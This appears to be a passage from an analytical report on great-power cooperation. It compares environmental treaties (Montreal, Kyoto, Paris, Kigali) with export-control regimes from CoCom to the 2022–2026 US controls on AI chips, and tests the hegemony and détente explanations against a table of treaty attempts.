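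Substitutes for CFCs help explain why the treaty became stricter. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union and China, and within weeks DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. Benedick told the Senate that companies found solutions much sooner and at much lower cost than anyone had predicted. DuPont and its British rival ICI expected to sell the replacements. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) describes both companies as important in shaping their governments' positions.

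Of the three explanations, American influence has the most support, provided the explanation includes why the United States used it. An observer in 1986 could have seen that the United States stood to gain from a treaty even if it bore much of the cost, and that American industry preferred international rules to national ones. Nobody could have been sure then that the substitutes would be cheap.

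### Kyoto, a binding treaty without the United States

Carbon dioxide comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas, which supplied most of the world's energy when governments first negotiated over climate change. Replacing CFCs affected a few industries, but cutting carbon dioxide would affect nearly every industry. In 1992 governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set a general aim without binding limits. The US Senate approved it within months. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*, the convention became the foundation for later accords.

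The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 added binding limits that required industrial countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States accepted a 7 per cent cut. If such agreements depend on a dominant power or on good relations between the great powers, conditions in 1997 were close to ideal.

In July 1997, before the Kyoto treaty was agreed, the Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Kyoto set no emissions limits for China or India. President Clinton's government signed it but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, four months before his government rejected the biological weapons protocol.

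The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a fixed delay before its limits applied to them, while Kyoto set no date for limiting their emissions. Kyoto also had no trade limits on outsiders, so a country that stayed out could keep selling to members on the same terms as before. For the United States, membership meant high costs at home and no protection against Chinese competition. Under Montreal, American companies had faced higher costs without a treaty than with one.

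Kyoto came into force without the United States. It needed ratification by countries with 55 per cent of the industrial world's 1990 emissions, and because the United States had about 36 per cent, almost all the other large emitters had to join. The European Union persuaded Russia to ratify in 2004, after agreeing to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. This illustrates Keohane's point that states other than the dominant one can lead. It also shows the limits of such leadership, because the treaty did not limit emissions from China and the United States, the world's two largest emitters.

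### The 2014 announcement and the Paris Agreement

In November 2014 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced climate goals together in Beijing. The United States intended to cut its emissions by 26–28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025, and China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. Relations were strained at the time, as American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers in May with hacking American companies, and China was building artificial islands in the South China Sea. Both leaders announced goals their governments were planning for domestic reasons, and neither accepted a legal duty to meet them.

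The Paris Agreement of December 2015 used the same method for the whole world. The treaty obliges members to publish a climate plan every five years and report on progress, but each government chooses its own target and breaks no law by missing it. To let the United States join, negotiators avoided any new legal duty that would have needed Senate approval, because Obama could not have won the required two-thirds vote. In the last hours American lawyers found that a sentence on rich countries' targets used "shall" where they had expected "should", and the French chairman had it changed.

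The Paris Agreement shows that rivals can join the same agreement when relations are tense, but it does not make a state give anything up. Almost every country has joined because membership requires so little. Its lack of legal force also made it easy to leave. President Trump took the United States out in 2020, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in 2026, each time without a vote in Congress.

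### Why Kigali was cheap

Companies that gave up CFCs turned to other chemicals, including hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but some trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016, the members of the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to limit HFCs too. The Kigali Amendment is binding and sets different schedules for different groups of countries.

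China accepted the Kigali Amendment in June 2021, and the US Senate approved it on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Relations between the two countries were bad throughout. In August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In October, between the Senate's vote and the formal ratification, the United States imposed broad controls on sales of advanced computer chips to China.

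The amendment required almost nothing new of American companies. In December 2020 Congress had passed, and Trump had signed, a law ordering an 85 per cent cut in HFCs by 2036, the same cut the treaty required. The Congressional Record (2022) of the Senate debate notes that the government was already carrying it out. But the amendment bans trade in HFCs with non-members from 2033, and Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment* reported industry groups' warning that American producers would lose markets if the country stayed outside. In OPB's *The U.S. ratifies treaty to phase down HFCs* (2022), Kevin Fay, who directed one of these groups, said ratification would improve access to markets in which competition was global, "China being the fiercest".

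The Kigali Amendment gave China time to cut HFCs. According to NRDC's *China Accepts Kigali Amendment, Will Phase Down HFCs*, China must freeze its production and use from 2024 at a level based largely on 2020–2022, a period that had not ended when it joined. The limit falls to 90 per cent of that level in 2029 and 70 per cent in 2035. China can also draw on the fund set up in 1990.

Senators considered the rivalry with China. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate Ratifies Anti-Consumer Kigali Amendment*, which opposes the treaty, welcomed an amendment to the Senate's resolution that challenged China's status as a developing country. But that status was part of the bargain that had brought China into the treaty, and the Senate approved the treaty without requiring that the status change first.

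Kigali is the clearest case in this group of a binding limit that the United States and China accepted while they were open rivals. Both gave up production of something valuable, which neither did in Paris. The reporting rules, trade limits and fund already existed, so they did not have to build a new institution. This supports Keohane's view that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Kigali is weaker evidence about military technology, because neither government feared that the other would gain a strategic advantage by cheating on refrigerants.

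### The American withdrawal, 2025–2026

On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and the exit took effect on 27 January 2026. A separate withdrawal from the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved, is due to take effect in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). No earlier president had tried to leave the convention, and lawyers disagree about whether a successor could rejoin it without another Senate vote.

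The United States has also used its power to stop agreements among other countries. In October 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, met to adopt a charge on greenhouse gases from ships. The United States threatened tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions against governments that supported the charge, and a majority voted to postpone the decision for a year. The designers of the Montreal Protocol had used a similar threat of lost trade to bring countries into that treaty. Two months before the shipping vote, talks in Geneva on a treaty against plastic pollution had broken down. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia had all opposed limits on plastic production.

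China has stayed in the climate agreements. Sadasivam (2025), reviewing the year for the environmental news site Grist, describes it as leading a race to build renewable energy while the United States isolated itself. China sells much of the equipment, so this also serves its economic interest. There is little sign that rivalry with China caused the American withdrawal. Trump has called global warming a "con job", and support for climate treaties in the United States has mostly followed party lines since Kyoto.

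The United States sent no delegation to the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, where 197 countries took part. Gelles and Friedman (2026) reported in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that this was its second consecutive absence. Other governments kept negotiating, but the withdrawal has had effects outside the talks. In *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, Harlan (2026) reported a UN estimate that the world would warm by 2.6°C this century even if the remaining countries kept their pledges, 0.3°C more than a comparable estimate a year earlier.

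Eighteen Democratic members of the House of Representatives went to Antalya to argue that the United States should rejoin the Paris Agreement. Their party had just won the midterm elections, but Congress cannot rejoin in the president's place. A new president could rejoin by sending a letter to the UN, as Biden did in 2021, and the agreement would apply again thirty days later.

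## Export controls, from CoCom to AI chips

Most export controls restrict trade with outsiders to keep a technology away from them, whereas the Montreal Protocol did so to persuade them to join. Great-power hostility should help export controls when only allies take part and hinder them when the rivals belong too.

The United States and its allies arranged the embargo on the Soviet bloc among themselves, as they have the present limits on selling AI chips to China. But Moscow has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement from the start.

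### An embargo without a treaty

In November 1949 the United States and six West European governments agreed to set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It met in an annexe of the American embassy in Paris. By the end of the Cold War it had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

CoCom had no founding treaty. A treaty would have needed votes in national parliaments, including those of France and Italy, where Communist parties were strong, so member governments kept the arrangement informal and at first secret. They agreed on lists of arms, nuclear materials and dual-use industrial goods to withhold from the Soviet Union and its allies, and each enforced the lists under its own laws. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could block the sale.

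Western Europe depended more on trade with the East than the United States did, but it also depended on American money. The Marshall Plan law of 1948 required officials to refuse a country supplies for making goods bound for the Soviet bloc if the United States would not have licensed the export of those goods itself. In 1951, during the Korean War, Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to end American aid to any country that knowingly let strategic goods reach the bloc. Presidents could waive the penalty in most cases and did so repeatedly, and no ally lost its aid.

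This resembles the behavior of the self-interested dominant state that Gilpin and Krasner described, but the threat had limits. In 1954, after Stalin's death, Britain pressed for more trade and the members cut the industrial list sharply. During the Korean War the members had agreed to a stricter embargo on China than on the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the stricter China controls in 1957 over American objections, and most of the others followed.

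American aid was shrinking by then, yet CoCom lasted another 37 years. Its members agreed on who the enemy was but disagreed about which goods to restrict. American officials often wanted to withhold anything that would strengthen the Soviet economy, while the Europeans and Japanese preferred to ban only goods with a direct military use. During the détente of the 1970s, all the members, including the United States, asked for more exceptions.

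The sharpest quarrel over the scope of export controls came in 1982. After Poland's government imposed martial law, the Reagan administration tried to stop a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June it extended its export ban to equipment that European companies made under American licences. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany backed their companies in carrying out the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban in November.

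### The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled machines for shaping ships' propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the computers that guided them. CoCom's lists covered such machines, so the sellers described them on the export papers as a simpler type. CoCom learned of the sale at the end of 1985, when a former employee of a trading company involved in it wrote to the committee. The affair became public in 1987.

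American officials said that the machines helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, which are harder to track. Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived, so the damage is hard to measure. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years, and Japan and Norway tightened their own enforcement.

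CoCom had no penalties of its own. Companies feared losing American customers, and that threat had replaced aid as Washington's main leverage. The allies tightened their embargo on the Soviet Union in the same year that Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which does not fit well with the idea that cooperation rises and falls with the general state of relations.

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994 because its members saw little reason to keep an embargo against the Soviet Union after it had collapsed. American leverage had helped to enforce the rules, but it was not enough to hold CoCom together, even after 1991, when American power had no equal. The members' cooperation also depended on having a common enemy.

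### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, which used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty already required its members to insist on international inspections when they sold nuclear material or specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons. From 1971 a committee of exporters under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, had been working out which goods this rule covered. But France, a leading exporter, had not signed the treaty. So in 1975 seven governments began meeting separately in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

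The Nuclear Suppliers Group, as it became, published its guidelines in 1978, when it had 15 members. They include a "trigger list" of reactors, fuel, plant and materials whose sale triggers conditions. The buyer's government must:

- promise not to use the goods in any nuclear explosive, which closed the loophole that India had used
- accept international inspection of them
- protect them against theft
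- impose the same conditions if it passes them on

The suppliers also promised restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, because either can produce material for a bomb. France had recently agreed to sell plutonium plants to Pakistan and South Korea, and West Germany had agreed to sell Brazil both kinds of plant. France and West Germany, both American allies, resisted stricter rules the most. The Soviet Union sided with the United States, as it later would in the last days of the Montreal talks.

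The group did not meet again until 1991, though the guidelines stayed in use throughout the tense early 1980s. It revived because of the discovery, after the Gulf War, that Iraq had built much of a secret bomb programme with imported goods that were not on the list. In 1992 the members added controls on dual-use goods and agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities.

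The United States later asked for an exception to the 1992 rule. In 2005 President George W. Bush promised India civilian nuclear trade, partly to win a partner against a rising China, although India had nuclear weapons and military plants closed to inspectors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, so all 45 members had to agree. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until September 2008, then gave way under heavy American pressure.

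China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and did not block India's exception to the group's export rules. It later built more reactors for Pakistan, India's rival, which had no exception. China argued that an agreement it made before joining the group covered the reactors. The United States disagreed but could not stop the sale. When India applied to join the group in 2016, China objected that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India is still not a member.

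The Nuclear Suppliers Group has worked best when neither great power had a stake in the country it was meant to restrain. Washington and Moscow could agree in 1975 because neither wanted other countries to follow India, which had tested a nuclear device the year before. By 2008 the United States saw India as a prospective partner and China had a partner in Pakistan, so each wanted an exception to the group's rules.

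Export control groups do not always need a rival as a member. Mostly Western governments formed the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. It coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods, and Egel and Vaynman credit it with important progress although Russia does not take part. Russia mattered more to the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it was one of the few countries that could sell a reactor.

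### The Wassenaar Arrangement

When CoCom closed, its members kept their control lists and negotiated a successor that would include Russia. Thirty-three governments approved the successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in July 1996. It now has 42 members, including Russia and Ukraine but not China.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, agree on lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods, and inform one another about certain sales and refusals. Each government decides for itself whether to allow a sale, without a veto by the others. The Western countries gave up the veto, which had been CoCom's main instrument, to bring Russia in. In return, Russia promised the United States in 1995 that it would sign no new contracts for arms sales to Iran, but it dropped that promise in 2000.

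An agreement signed in 1996 is consistent with both theories, so its weak terms are more informative than the fact that it was signed. Even in favourable conditions, Russia and the Western governments would commit only to exchanging information and keeping common lists.

Changes to the lists need consensus, so Russia can block any addition, even though most other members have directed their controls against it since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The others cannot expel Russia without its consent. Few significant additions have passed since the invasion.

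Members have worked around the rule instead of changing it. In September 2024 the United States introduced its own controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology, and offered easier trade to countries that adopted equivalent controls. Japan and several European governments did so. More than thirty governments also coordinate sanctions on technology exports to Russia outside the arrangement. The lists agreed before 2022 are still in force, as Keohane would expect. New controls now come mainly from groups of allies, as they did under CoCom.

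### Chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the sale to China of advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and items for supercomputers. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules a year later. Companies needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and officials would normally refuse one.

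The United States could impose the chip controls almost alone. It claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and every leading chip factory, including those in Taiwan, uses American tools or software. Chipmaking machines were harder to control. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and Japanese companies make other important equipment. If these companies had taken over the sales that American firms lost, the controls would have hurt those firms without doing much to slow China.

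In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington but never published a text. Japan controlled exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July. The Netherlands required export licences from September for some of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before its most advanced. Neither country's rules named China.

Japan and the Netherlands had their own worries about China's military, but they also knew that Washington might regulate their companies if they did not. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended American authority over chipmaking tools made abroad. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had similar controls. The exemption gave allies a reason to match American controls, much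 as the Battle Act had in the 1950s, when the incentive was American recovery aid.

### China's counter-measures

China also had materials it could withhold. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used to make strong magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two other metals used in electronics. In December 2024, the day after the new American rule on chipmaking tools, it banned their sale to the United States.

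In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China required export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks, some Western car factories had to stop work. On 9 October 2025 China also claimed authority over foreign-made products containing even tiny amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, much as the United States did over foreign-made chips. Trump responded by threatening an extra tariff of 100 per cent.

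Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in South Korea. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States did the same with a new rule that had extended its blacklists to companies owned by blacklisted ones. The chip controls and China's April licences stayed in place. The two rivals had agreed to restrain their export controls with little goodwill and no dominant power to arrange it, after each discovered that the other could shut its factories. But the bargain was political, temporary and easy to reverse. In November 2026 AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the tariff truce would probably depend on a further meeting in December.

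### The H200 licences

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. A rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

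In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). By August the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

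By then Beijing was the one holding back sales. China was issuing import licences case by case (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*) and wanted companies to keep most of the chips off the mainland so that domestic chipmakers would have customers. Regulators told the companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a shipment there could satisfy both governments.

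If export controls push a rival to build its own chips, Washington has less to offer by lifting the controls. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, acknowledged in November that China had placed few orders, though he thought its own chipmakers were probably many years behind.

### Data centres abroad and the quarrel with the Dutch

A Chinese company could use a chip without importing it by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

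Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 H200 chips, each rated at about 15,800 units. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, and to operators that take on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

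The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters report the sales. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

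The same rule formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses for chip sales worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Industry and allied governments had protested, and the Trump administration never enforced it. Washington has therefore dropped its plan to ration chips to friendly countries, but it has tightened its control over what China can access through them.

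The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new curbs to test a "fragile US-China detente". As in 1987, the leaders were easing relations while one side tightened its embargo on the other.

The MATCH Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would increase pressure on allied governments by giving them 150 days to align their controls with Washington's, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). It would cover more of ASML's DUV machines and the servicing of equipment already in China.

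*Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might lose all its Chinese business. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". In *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Chen (2026) cites that remark as evidence of a growing rift in the Western alliance. The Global Times has an interest in finding a rift, but the Dutch government has controlled ASML's sales to China for years and objects mainly to Washington making the decision. European governments made the same complaint about the Siberian pipeline in 1982, and Reagan gave way.

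### Legal force and the pattern behind each regime

| Arrangement | Are rivals inside? | What governments owe one another | Pattern it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | No | Common lists, with a veto over exceptions | Rivalry, enforced with American aid and later market access |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | Soviet Union, then Russia; China since 2004 | Common conditions of sale | Shared interest in keeping others out |
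| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | Russia, but not China | Common lists and exchange of information | A weak shared interest, in a period of good relations |
| Chip controls, since 2022 | No | An unpublished understanding | Rivalry, enforced with American control of key technology |

None of these is a binding agreement between governments. The closest is the Non-Proliferation Treaty's clause on nuclear exports, which binds the treaty's members whether or not they belong to the suppliers' group. National laws make the controls binding on companies, as in the Toshiba Machine case, but a government can change its own law without breaking a legally binding commitment, as Britain did over China in 1957 and the United States did over the H200.

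Allies can coordinate export controls without a treaty because each expects the others to want roughly the same thing, and because exporters who lose a sale to a foreign competitor have a strong incentive to report it. Neither condition holds between rivals. An arrangement against China also requires nothing of China, so it doesn't need China's signature or inspectors there.

American dominance explains how export controls are enforced better than it explains when they begin and end. The United States organised an embargo around 1950 and another in 2022, when its share of world output was smaller than in 1950, and it let one lapse in the 1990s, when its lead over any rival was greatest. The only restraint on export controls that Washington and Beijing have agreed on since 2022 is the truce of October 2025.

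## What the cases and the treaty counts show together

Allies organised their embargoes in years of hostility, as one would expect of governments with a common enemy. Agreements that include the enemy are the harder test of whether cooperation depends on great-power relations. The table lists 28 attempts at such agreements between 1922 and 2025, followed by the two main embargoes. It includes failures as well as signed treaties, but leaves out steps that set no limits, such as the 1963 hotline.

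"Relations" describes how the main rivals were getting along when they signed or gave up. "US lead" marks the two periods of American predominance, 1945–49 and 1991 to about 2014. A "real limit" is a binding agreement that took effect and made at least one great power give something up, which was the earlier test of importance.

| Attempt | Relations | Power | Members | Binding | Means of checking | Result |
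|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | Mixed | Shared | Inclusive | Yes | From outside | Real limit on battleships |
| Geneva naval talks, 1927 | Good | Shared | Inclusive | Intended | From outside | Talks failed |
| London naval treaty, 1930 | Good | Shared | Inclusive | Yes | From outside | Real limit on smaller warships |
| Atomic control plan, 1946 | Bad | US lead | Inclusive | Intended | International ownership, inspectors | Talks failed |
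| Partial test ban, 1963 | Mixed | Shared | Inclusive | Yes | From outside | Real limit, but testing went underground |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Mixed | Shared | Inclusive | Intended | Inspectors | Talks failed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Mixed | Shared | Inclusive | Yes | Inspectors in non-nuclear states | Main burden fell on other countries |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Good | Shared | Inclusive | Yes | From outside | Real limit on launchers and defences |
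| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Good | Shared | Inclusive | Yes | None | US had already stopped, Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | Good | Shared | Inclusive | No | Inspectors in buyers' countries | Conditions on sales to others |
| SALT II, 1979 | Mixed | Shared | Inclusive | Never in force | From outside | Both sides mostly kept to it until 1986 |
| Air pollution convention, 1979 | Mixed | Shared | Inclusive | Yes | Monitoring stations | No figures or dates |
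| First INF talks, 1980–83 | Bad | Shared | Inclusive | Intended | Inspectors | Talks failed |
| Sulphur protocol, 1985 | Bad | Shared | Inclusive, without the US | Yes | Monitoring stations | Easy terms for Moscow |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Good | Shared | Inclusive | Yes | Own reports, air measurements | Real limit on CFCs |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Good | Shared | Inclusive | Yes | Inspectors | Real limit, missiles destroyed |
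| START I, 1991 | Good | Shared | Inclusive | Yes | Inspectors | Real limit, large cuts |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Good | US lead | Inclusive | Yes | Inspectors | Real limit, declared stocks destroyed |
| START II, 1993 | Good | US lead | Inclusive | Never in force | Inspectors | No effect |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | Good | US lead | Inclusive, without China | No | None | Shared lists |
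| Complete test ban, 1996 | Good | US lead | Inclusive | Never in force | Monitoring stations, inspectors | Moratoria instead |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Good | US lead | Inclusive, without the US | Yes | Own reports | No limit on the US or China |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | Good | US lead | Inclusive | Intended | Visits, investigations | US ended the talks |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Good | US lead | Inclusive | Yes | None of its own | US had already announced its cut |
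| New START, 2010 | Good | US lead | Inclusive | Yes | Inspectors | Real limit until 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Bad | Shared | Inclusive | Procedures only | Own reports | Each country sets its own target |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Bad | Shared | Inclusive | Yes | Own reports | Real limit on HFCs |
| US–China export truce, 2025 | Bad | Shared | Inclusive | No | None | New rules suspended for a year |
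| CoCom, 1949 | Bad | US lead | Allied | No | Members police their own firms | Embargo lasted until 1994 |
| Chip controls, 2023 | Bad | Shared | Allied | No | Members police their own firms | In force |

### Testing the hegemony view

Ten of the 28 inclusive attempts produced a real limit. Only two of the nine made under an American lead did, the chemical weapons ban and New START, compared with eight of the nineteen made when power was shared. The Washington naval treaty, the 1963 test ban and the missile agreements of 1972 contradict the strict claim that cooperation requires a dominant state.

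Dominance also failed in two different ways. In 1946 the dominant state wanted an agreement and its rival refused. From 1997 to 2001 the US Senate or president turned down the Kyoto Protocol, the complete test ban and the biological weapons protocol, which most other governments wanted. A theory about a leader who can get others to join explains neither failure well, because the first depended on a rival strong enough to refuse and the second on a leader with little to gain.

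These proportions depend, however, on when we date the start of American dominance. Soviet power was already failing between 1985 and 1991. If we date American dominance from 1985, the sulphur protocol, the INF Treaty, the Montreal Protocol and START I move into the group made under an American lead. The count would then be five of thirteen under an American lead and five of fifteen otherwise, so the two proportions would be similar. The strict claim would still fail, because the treaties of 1922 and 1972 would stay in the same group.

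### Testing the détente view

Attempts made when relations were good produced a real limit more often, in seven of sixteen cases, against two of six in mixed years and one of six in bad ones. This supports Payne's mild claim that hostility frustrates arms control. The Kigali Amendment contradicts the strict claim that rivals must get on well first, and the treaties of 1922 and 1963 are hard to reconcile with it. Still, nine attempts in good years brought no real limit, most clearly the Geneva naval talks, START II, the complete test ban and the biological weapons protocol.

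Only one of the six attempts in bad years succeeded, and it concerned refrigerants. Two concerned weapons, and both failed, but two failures are too few to prove much. The scarcity of weapons attempts may itself support the détente view, if hostile governments seldom get as far as discussing a text.

Four of the ten real limits also came from talks that began in tense times. Negotiations on the test ban opened in 1958, on chemical weapons in 1980 and on START I in 1982, and the talks that produced the INF Treaty resumed in 1985. All four negotiations ended while tensions were easing. Hostility did not stop governments from starting to negotiate, but they seem to have needed better relations to finish.

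Relations appear to matter most when a deal needs inspectors. In six attempts the parties meant to check one another's forces from outside, without inspectors, and four of these produced real limits, two in mixed years and two in good ones. In ten others, governments negotiated over letting foreigners inspect the great powers' own weapons or factories. The three in mixed or bad years all failed. Of the seven in good years, four produced real limits and three produced a text that never took effect. This fits the transparency–security trade-off, since secrets are more dangerous in the hands of a government that might attack. But all seven attempts in good years date from 1987 to 2010, when Moscow was weakening or already weak, so the table cannot separate the effect of friendlier relations from that of Soviet decline.

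The table may also overstate how much good relations lead to treaties, since the 1963 test ban and the INF Treaty both helped to improve relations. If we coded relations as they stood a year before signature, the test ban would move from the mixed group to the bad one, and the gap between good and bad years would narrow.

*To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the superpowers' nuclear arms race with the nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France. The superpowers negotiated for decades, while Britain and France never tried to agree on limits. The essay examines whether the rivals had a standard for comparing their forces, whether they had good intelligence about each other, and whether they connected the arms race with the rest of their diplomacy. Only the last differed between the two cases. Britain and France largely kept their naval rivalry apart from their other dealings,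 whereas arms were central to relations between Washington and Moscow. The essay is presented as a preliminary study because two cases cannot represent all arms races. Its finding differs from the détente view in that rivals negotiated because arms were part of a larger relationship, which could be a bad one.

Fear of what could happen without cooperation may matter too. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the Cuban missile crisis made the danger of nuclear war vivid to Cold War leaders and that their successors have experienced nothing comparable. The 1963 test ban fits this account better than anything else in the table. But Weisiger doubts that false alarms, such as Moscow's alarm at the routine Western exercise Able Archer in 1983, made governments much readier to negotiate. Officials also hesitate to look eager for talks, in case the other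 side demands political concessions in return, for example over Ukraine.

### Counting treaties instead

Twenty-eight attempts are too few for confident statistics, and many are not independent because they involve the same two governments. A count of all treaties avoids that problem but gives less detail about each one. *When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014) counts the multilateral treaties that governments deposited with the UN Secretary-General.

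| Deposited with the UN | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New multilateral treaties | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 37 | 20 |
| All entries, with protocols and amendments | – | 57 | 102 | 99 | 109 | 77 |

The number of new treaties hardly changed while great-power relations went from the Korean War to détente and back to hostility. The 1970s do not stand out, as they should if good relations produced treaties in general. The broader count did jump in that decade, but it was almost as high in the tense 1980s. Neither view would have predicted the fall in the 2000s, when American predominance was at or near its height and relations with Moscow and Beijing were workable. Governments deposited 20 new treaties in the first half of the 1990s, 17 in the second half, and 12 and 9 in the next two five-year periods.

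We cannot learn much about weapons from these figures. The UN series omits the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1963 test ban and the biological weapons ban because the United States, Britain and Russia, rather than the UN, hold the official copies. It omits the missile treaties because they had only two parties. It does include the chemical weapons ban, the comprehensive test ban and the Montreal Protocol, along with many treaties unrelated to security. The series is best read as a measure of governments' general interest in global treaties.

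Other records also point to a declining interest in making treaties. In the UN's larger treaty series, multilateral entries fell from 406 in the 1990s to 262 in the 2000s. Presidents sent the US Senate 210 treaties in the 1990s and 136 in the 2000s. The drop was smaller in the Dutch records, from 619 multilateral treaties to 587, so its size depends partly on what each register includes.

Later writers have sometimes mistaken these decade totals for yearly ones. Ampong (2025), in the newspaper column *Why global law-making has stalled, and what still works*, says that the twentieth century averaged more than thirty new multilateral agreements a year, and that countries this century struggle to produce two. Thirty a year would have meant 1,500 treaties between 1950 and 2000, but the UN collection had 507 entries when Pauwelyn and colleagues were writing. The number of new treaties actually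 fell from between three and four a year to two, a decline of nearly half rather than the more than nine-tenths that Ampong's figures imply.

### The count since 2010

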